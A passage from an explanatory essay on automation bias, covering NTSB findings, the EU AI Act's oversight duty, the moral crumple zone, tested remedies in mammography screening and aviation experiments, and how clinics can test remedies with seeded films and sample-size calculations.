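The NTSB's record shows that blaming an operator's reliance does not inevitably lead to training and exhortation. Such blame could still make these remedies more likely, since a label could influence many committees without influencing the NTSB. The NTSB has specialist staff, and in San Antonio it had a record of where the driver looked and how the monitor responded. A hospital panel with a few interviews and one missed cancer is much less able to propose a specific design change. The NTSB also sends its recommendations to organisations that can change many vehicles at once, while a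 hospital panel often has authority only over its own staff.

The label may still have influenced the recommendations. Two of the six are about detecting when a driver has stopped paying attention, and the NTSB did not ask Ford to improve the car's ability to detect a stationary vehicle. Someone who began with the car's failure to brake might have put that improvement first. But a recent federal standard for automatic emergency braking already covers this kind of crash, which gave the NTSB another reason to leave it out.

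### A legal duty to make people aware

The European Union's AI Act puts a label and a remedy in the same clause. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and paragraph 4(b) covers "automation bias", the possible tendency of overseers to rely or over-rely on a system's output. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must enable overseers "to remain aware" of this tendency.

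Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to too few parties. Providers control the design of the interface and the instructions. But the research reviewed in the paper also links automation bias to tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and whether people have to answer for their decisions. These depend largely on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In the invented screening case, the tool's maker could tell the reader about automation bias, but only the clinic could shorten a session of 80 films.

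Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read Articles 14 and 26 together and hold deployers responsible for the causes they control. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat Article 14 as a duty to print a warning. A provider could meet that duty without changing a confusing screen, even though it can control the screen's design.

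The provision can be defended. Legal scholars had long asked lawmakers to take account of how people behave, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe that this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Scientists still disagree about the causes of automation bias and how to reduce it, so a fixed list of measures might not suit every kind of system. Besides awareness, the same paragraph of Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to understand a system's limitations, disregard its output and stop it. Above all, the article requires oversight to be effective, so Laux and Ruschemeier reject the view that providers need only offer information, even if it makes no one more aware.

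They propose that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. This would let the expected measures change as evidence accumulates, and would cover other biases too. For example, the Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A provider worried only about automation bias might display so many doubts about its system's output that overseers began rejecting correct advice, such as true prompts in breast screening.

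Enforcing the duty will be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a single decision will rarely prove that automation bias occurred, and repeating the decision under experimental conditions would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts, who might examine the information overseers received or look for signs of inattention in the timing of their decisions. The NTSB's recommendations are easier to check. A tester in a car can repeatedly look away for short periods and see whether the monitor gives a warning.

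The wording of Article 14 fits the idea that naming a mental tendency leads people to choose remedies aimed at the mind. However, Laux and Ruschemeier quote an earlier opinion in which the European Parliament went further, calling for safety by design and meaningful oversight based on appropriate training to overcome automation bias. The same label therefore accompanied two different remedies while the EU was developing its policy. Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the Act's legislative history to explain why the final text mentions automation bias at all, so the label can't be shown to have determined the choice of awareness as the remedy.

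The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that amendments had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that help decide who gets a job, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices.

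### Blame and the moral crumple zone

Labels also affect who has to make changes after an error. If a hospital attributes a missed cancer to the reader's over-reliance on the tool, its maker has less reason to redesign it and the hospital has less reason to reduce the reader's workload. Both organisations may therefore prefer that explanation, even if everyone is being honest.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs moral and legal responsibility, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it.

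The idea fits only part of the BlueCruise cases. The San Antonio driver could have looked at the road, and the Philadelphia driver chose to drive while impaired and far above the speed limit. But neither controlled how the monitor measured attention or whether the cruise control would slow for a stationary car. According to the owner's manual, drivers were responsible for keeping their eyes on the road "at all times". That described their task correctly, but a manufacturer could also use it to argue that any crash following a lapse of attention was the driver's fault.

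A duty to make people aware of automation bias could have a similar effect. Suppose a clinic can show that it warned a reader about the bias, and the reader then misses an unmarked cancer near the end of a long session. The warning makes it easier to argue that the reader should have known better, although it gave the reader no extra time to search the film.

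## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

Warning readers about automation bias is worthwhile if they then miss fewer cancers, even if the clinic's main motive is to protect itself from blame. Whether the warning works depends on why readers miss cancers. It is unlikely to help a reader who already knows that the tool makes mistakes and spends half the session working through false prompts.

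Alberdi and colleagues drew their causal diagram to help designers pick a chain of causes that leads to missed targets and look for a change that would break it. They caution that breaking one chain may bring no benefit if most misses arise through a different one.

### Remedies for each mechanism

The table matches the mechanisms described earlier with changes that could interrupt them. Most of these pairings are guesses based on how each mechanism works, and experimenters have tested only a few.

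| Mechanism | Changes that could interrupt it | Popular remedies that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| False prompts use up time and attention | Fewer false prompts; fewer cases per session | Warnings that the tool is fallible |
| The reader discounts a true prompt among false ones | A limit on prompts per case; a display of how strong each prompt is | Warnings, which may make the reader discount even more |
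| The reader has learned that no prompt usually means no cancer | A full search before the prompts appear; practice on films where the tool fails | A reminder to verify each prompt |
| The reader uses a missing prompt as a diagnosis | Software that sends every dropped recall to a second reader | Training in how to search a film |
| The reader has raised the threshold for recall | Feedback on similar spots read with and without the tool; room for more recalls | A log of provisional decisions |
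| The reader hands over responsibility out of trust | Experience of the tool's failures; accurate figures for its misses | Fewer false prompts, which may increase trust |
| The reader makes less effort because a tool is present | Individual feedback on test films | A second person, who may also make less effort |
| The reader is uncertain and has no better source | Earlier films within reach; a colleague to consult | Advice to trust one's own judgement |
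| The reader counts the same evidence twice | A display of the information the aid used | A rule to check everything again |

Some of these changes work against each other. Fewer false prompts would save time and make the true ones more convincing, but readers might then trust the tool more and search unmarked films less. Alberdi and colleagues suggest giving the tool settings that an organisation can adjust after seeing how people use it.

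### Deciding before the prompts appear

Alberdi and colleagues use one remedy to show how a sensible idea can fail. Suppose a designer thinks that readers miss cancers because they search films less thoroughly when the tool hasn't marked them. The designer therefore requires readers to record a provisional decision, and take responsibility for it, before the tool shows its prompts. Readers don't yet know whether there are any prompts, so a lack of them can't lead readers to cut the search short.

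The rule may still fail if logging takes time that readers need for searching. In the invented session of 80 films, an extra 15 seconds per film would add 20 minutes. If the main problem was a raised threshold, the rule may restore the search without preventing the misses. A reader who is waiting for the prompts will log "no recall" first.

In the United States, the FDA already requires readers to look at the film before they see the prompts. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this order on University of Warwick students with no medical training. Each student searched 1,000 mammogram images under each of two conditions. Kunar had inserted a cancer into one image in ten. In these 100 images, the prompt was correct in 60, in the wrong place in 20, and absent in 20.

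Twenty students saw the prompts straight away in one condition and only after giving a first answer in the other. They missed 29% of the cancers with immediate prompts and 21% when they searched first, with no significant difference in false alarms. The improvement came mainly from images with a prompt in the wrong place. The difference was not significant on images with no prompt, so the experiment gives little support to searching first as a remedy for the omission errors that Alberdi and colleagues had in mind.

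When the prompt was correct, searching first made students miss more cancers (11%, compared with 6% when they saw the prompt at once). Kunar suggests that they may have stuck to their first answer.

Whether searching first is worth that loss depends on how often the tool fails. In the experiment it failed on 40% of the cancers. Kunar's figures imply that searching first prevented between 14 and 28 misses in every 100 such cancers, depending on how she averaged the three kinds of image. If a tool failed on only 10 cancers in 100 and the effects stayed the same, searching first would prevent between one and three misses among those 10 but cause four or five among the 90 that the tool marked correctly. The remedy that helped in the experiment would therefore increase the total number of missed cancers with this better tool.

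One objection to the FDA's order, in which readers search the image before seeing the prompts, is that they may search less carefully because they expect the prompts to catch what they miss. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image in that first search than people who had no tool. She thinks her own results suggest otherwise, but she compared searching first with seeing the prompts immediately and had no group without a tool. The first search in her study could therefore have been worse than an unaided search, yet better than one with the prompts already on the screen.

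In another experiment, Kunar let students ask for the prompts after their first answer, and they did so on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the prompts appeared automatically (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Many students answered in under a fifth of a second, too fast for a real search, and Kunar had to discard 14% of the data. Even in the second experiment, where the data were cleaner, the first look lasted only about 1.3 seconds on average. Professional readers take much longer, so the size of these effects in a clinic is unknown.

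In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported an experiment in which 199 people received simulated AI advice on choosing food. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these three designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice with an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an organisation that adopts such a design should expect complaints and perhaps attempts to get round it.

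Bad advice can still mislead people who decide before seeing it. All the physicians in the 2026 dermatology experiment decided first, but when wrong advice contradicted a correct answer, they abandoned that answer about a third of the time.

### Warnings and training

Later experiments with the same kind of mammogram task tested warnings about the prompts. People given a mild warning that the prompts could cause them to miss a cancer performed no differently from people told about the prompts' benefits. When half the images contained a cancer, a much stronger warning, that the prompts were often wrong and people should ignore them, reduced false alarms and also reduced missed cancers if the prompt was in the wrong place. When only one image in ten contained a cancer, the stronger warning reduced false alarms but did not significantly reduce missed cancers.

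The comparison group in those experiments was told to use the prompts, so some of the difference may have come from that encouragement rather than from the warnings given to the other group. A clinic also couldn't sensibly buy a tool and tell its staff to ignore it. Neither the warnings nor searching first significantly reduced misses on images with no prompt, which is where a tool that fails to prompt causes harm.

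Skitka compared several remedies in a second experiment for NASA, using the same simulated flying task as in the first. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the automated monitor's directives against the gauges and map, and others were told that they must. A third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of each group, the word "Verify" appeared beside every directive.

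| Remedy | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| A second crew member | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| The word "Verify" beside each directive | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| An instruction that people must verify | No significant effect | 3.31 out of 6, against 3.84 with ordinary training; not significant |
| Teaching about the two errors, plus the instruction to verify | No significant effect | 2.59 out of 6 |

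Teaching students about the errors reduced commission errors by about a third, but they still followed more than two of the six wrong directives. The result for pairs is discouraging, but the experimenters had also given the second crew member 75 multiplication problems to do, and a partner with no other task might have caught more errors.

It is easier to understand why none of the four remedies reduced omission errors. The instruction to verify applied only to directives, and the monitor gave no directive when it missed an event, so someone could follow the instruction perfectly and still miss every unannounced event.

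Manzey's group in Berlin tried letting people experience the failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students on the spacecraft simulation described earlier, with an aid that both announced and diagnosed faults. They told all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training.

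In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been told about failures, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The second group also checked the system more often while the aid was silent, making about 19 requests for information a minute, compared with 14 in the first group.

Three faults later the aid missed another, and the difference between the groups had almost gone, with 22% and 18% overlooking it. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. Clinics can't rely on readers learning from failures in this way, because a reader may not hear about a missed cancer for years.

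The training did not reduce the other kind of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, in roughly equal shares of the two groups. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory had the opposite result. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function that people use. A reader who practises only on false prompts may therefore not learn to notice when the aid misses something.

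These were small experiments with students, who took the test on the same day as the training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures strongly affected people's later behaviour, which supports the general idea. None of this shows how long the lesson lasts in a job where the aid is right for months on end.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Errors did remain in every trained group described here, so training did not eliminate the bias. But the conclusion is too pessimistic as advice on what to try, because a fall from 80% to 18% would be well worth having if it lasted.

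The recent trial in Pakistan doesn't settle whether training helps, because it had no untrained group. All the doctors had taken a course on AI, and those given flawed advice still scored lower than those given correct advice, but untrained doctors might have done worse. Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for how well users must understand a system before they operate it, although their study of Airbus and Boeing cockpits concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

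### Making people answer for their decisions

An organisation can also tell operators they will have to account for their decisions. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors of both kinds when experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or decision accuracy.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference, perhaps because the pilots already felt so accountable that an experimenter couldn't add much. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same association among students and pilots. This doesn't show that feeling accountable prevents errors, because careful people may both feel more accountable and check more.

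In a smaller study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

Paying people for accuracy is another incentive, though it had only a limited effect in the experiments with film questions. Either incentive can help only people who have spare time or attention. A reader who is already working as fast as possible can respond to more accountability only by falling behind or by recalling more women to be safe.

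### Explaining the advice

Explanations may not help people spot bad advice from a decision aid, though many designers hope they will. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the combined decisions were no better than when people saw only the AI's confidence.

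In a more encouraging 2023 study using mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer much easier to check. If checking an explanation is as hard as doing the task, people have no reason to check it. Extra effort also put people off in the labelling experiment mentioned at the start. An organisation may get more from making errors easy to check and correct than from asking people to be more critical.

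Explanations are of limited use in alerting tools, because when the tool marks nothing, there is no mark to explain. A designer could display how thoroughly the software assessed each area, or which kinds of cancer it often misses, but that would be a different remedy and would need its own test.

Having the aid do less may not help much either. Manzey and colleagues varied how much of the work an aid took over in their life-support simulation. At each level, some participants checked incompletely and some accepted wrong diagnoses.

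### Strong and weak actions

Hospital safety teams often choose remedies using an action hierarchy, which ranks a remedy as stronger the less it depends on people remembering to do the right thing. A widely used version comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and appears in *RCA²*, a 2015 guide by the National Patient Safety Foundation. *RCA²* advises teams to include at least one strong or intermediate action after each review. The last column of the table applies the hierarchy to the screening tool.

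| Strength | Examples from the hierarchy | Possible action for a screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Physical changes, simpler processes, controls that make a wrong action impossible | Software that withholds the prompts until the reader has logged a decision |
| Intermediate | Lower workload, fewer distractions, better software, checklists, simulation training with refreshers | Shorter sessions, a telephone-free reading room, practice on films where the tool fails |
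| Weak | Warnings, new policies, double checks, ordinary training | A notice about automation bias, or a memo telling readers to search every film |

The ranking makes sense for hazards that someone can remove. If two gas connectors have different shapes, even a tired nurse can't plug in the wrong one, whereas a poster about connectors works only if the nurse remembers it. The reasoning comes largely from industrial safety, where engineers prefer guarding a machine to telling workers to keep their hands away from it.

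There is little direct evidence that strong actions prevent more harm in hospitals, partly because hospitals seldom measure what happens after they act. Based on a study of hospital teams, Elisa Liberati and colleagues argued in 2018 that lessons from high-risk industries may not transfer straightforwardly to health care.

The experiments on decision aids only partly support the ranking. The instruction to verify and the word "Verify", both weak actions, failed. Practice with real failures, which counts as simulation training and is therefore an intermediate action, worked for the failure that people had practised. Two other results do not fit the ranking. Teaching people about the two errors, which is ordinary training, reduced commission errors, but adding a second crew member did not. Making people search first, which is a strong action if software enforces it, led Kunar's students to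 miss more of the correctly marked cancers.

The hierarchy therefore helps predict whether a change will take effect when staff are busy, but not whether it addresses the mechanism behind the error. Software that withholds the prompts will reliably make every reader log a decision, even if the real problem is a raised threshold.

### When a remedy helps some patients and harms others

A remedy that reduces errors on some cases may increase them on others. Suppose a screening programme includes 70 cancers that are easy to find and 10 that are hard to find. Without the tool, readers find 80% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. With it, they find 88% of the easy ones but only 30% of the hard ones.

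| | Cancers | Missed without the tool | Missed with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70 | 14 | 8.4 |
| Hard | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| All | 80 | 19 | 15.4 |

The tool prevents 5.6 misses among the easy cancers and causes 2 among the hard ones. Total misses fall from 19 to 15.4, so a manager who saw only the totals would call the tool a success.

That conclusion assumes that all misses are equally bad. If missing a hard cancer is *w* times as bad as missing an easy one, the tool does net harm when

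2 × *w* > 5.6, or *w* > 2.8

Hard cancers might deserve a higher weight if, for instance, they tended to grow faster, or a lower one if they were mostly small and slow-growing. Doctors can provide evidence about the consequences, but choosing the weight also requires judging how to compare harms to different people.

The tool's effect also depends on the mix of cancers. With these detection rates, it reduces total misses only if fewer than 23 of the 80 cancers are hard. A clinic with older equipment or different patients could therefore install the same tool, train its readers in the same way and end up with more misses than before.

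Suppose the clinic adopts a remedy, such as a compulsory first search, that brings detection of hard cancers back to 50% but lowers detection of easy ones from 88% to 84%. The clinic would then miss 11.2 easy cancers and 5 hard ones, or 16.2 in all, slightly more than with the tool alone. The remedy is still better if a missed hard cancer counts more than 1.4 times as much as a missed easy one. It also leaves neither group of women worse off than before the tool was introduced, which some people would consider more important than the total.

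Alberdi and colleagues call this kind of effect a transfer of risk. A medical aid could reduce risk for the average patient but increase it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group, or help most doctors while making a few worse. The reanalysis of the British trial suggested such a transfer. The harm it found among six able readers is too little evidence to justify taking the tool from the best staff, but it is a good reason to report results separately by reader and type of case.

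### Testing a remedy with known cases

A clinic that waits for real errors will learn very slowly whether a remedy has worked. In the first invented example, the tool left one cancer unmarked among 1,000 women, so the clinic would have only one case in which to check whether readers have become better at catching what the tool misses.

Safety staff can speed this up by seeding, or mixing films with known answers into ordinary work. Kunar describes a study by Evans and colleagues, who put a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinical reading session and found that trained readers missed it 30% of the time. Old films are safest because no current patient is at risk, but someone has to remove the results from the clinic's records before anyone acts on them.

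Seeding too many cancers into a test session, for example in half the films, could make any remedy look effective, because people search better when targets are common. In a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, also cited by Kunar, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared one time in ten, and 30% when they appeared one time in a hundred.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a related exercise for users of AI systems in general. An investigator secretly puts a mistake into the AI's advice and sees whether the user rejects it. The paper compares this to the fake scam emails companies send to test their staff. Before the drill, the investigator chooses the kind of mistake and assesses the danger. Afterwards, the investigator corrects any harm, debriefs the user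 and considers what to change. The drill should take place only in a separate training environment where a false answer could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons.

Hunter and colleagues propose drills that insert a mistake into the AI's advice and record who accepts it, but they report no trial results. They acknowledge that drills could make staff anxious, push some of them into rejecting good advice, or drive them to AI systems that their employer doesn't monitor. The paper defines over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the user would have solved better alone, but the drills don't measure how the same user would have done alone. If a mistake were subtle enough to fool a competent person working unaided, the investigator would flag people who weren't over-relying. The drills would also pass anyone who rejects everything the AI suggests.

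A clinic can avoid both problems by including several kinds of seeded film and counting the results separately:

- cancers that the tool leaves unmarked
- cancers that it marks only in the wrong place
- cancers that it marks correctly
- healthy women's films, with and without false prompts

Some readers should also read the same films without the tool, as a baseline. The clinic should count misses on marked and unmarked cancers separately, because a warning could reduce misses on unmarked cancers but increase them on marked ones, which a combined total would hide. It should also record reading time, since a remedy that adds 20 minutes to a session may cause errors in the last few films.

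It also helps to measure the mechanism the remedy was supposed to change. If the aim was to restore a full search, gaze records or search times on unmarked films should change along with the misses. If misses fall but the search looks the same, something else probably caused the improvement, such as a greater willingness to recall women, which may also mean needless tests for healthy women.

### How many decisions a test needs

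Suppose that readers miss 50% of unmarked cancers and the clinic hopes to reduce this to 40%. It assigns readers at random to work with or without the remedy. By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of decisions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

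where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With miss rates of 0.5 and 0.4,

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385

In ordinary screening, each group would need about 385,000 women to include 385 unmarked cancers. Smaller effects need far more cases, and the clinic would need about 1,560 decisions per group to detect a fall from 50% to 45%.

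The formula treats every decision as independent, but decisions by the same reader tend to be alike, because some people are simply better at the job. If each reader contributes *m* decisions, and the correlation between two decisions by one reader is ρ, the clinic has to multiply the total by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 decisions per reader and a modest correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The clinic then needs about 751 decisions per group, or 38 readers instead of 20. Recruiting more readers helps more than asking the same few to judge more films. Having each reader work both with and without the remedy, in random order, is often more efficient, but the remedy must leave no lasting effect, so this design can't be used to test training.

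The test must also be large enough to detect harm from the remedy. In Kunar's experiment, misses on correctly marked cancers rose from 6% to 11% when students searched first. A clinic would need about 485 decisions per group on such cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Finding no significant difference with only 50 decisions per group would provide almost no evidence that the remedy was safe.

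Few clinics have enough readers for a test of this size, so several would have to share films and results. A clinic that only compares the year before a remedy with the year after can easily draw the wrong conclusion, because clinics tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year will probably be better whatever they do. The maker may also have updated the software in the meantime. If a clinic can't randomise individual readers, it can introduce the remedy to one group at a time, in random order, and compare those readers with the ones still waiting.

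The clinic should repeat the seeded test some months after a good result, because readers go on learning from the tool. A reader who left training determined to search every film may drift back to a quick look after a few hundred unmarked films without a cancer.
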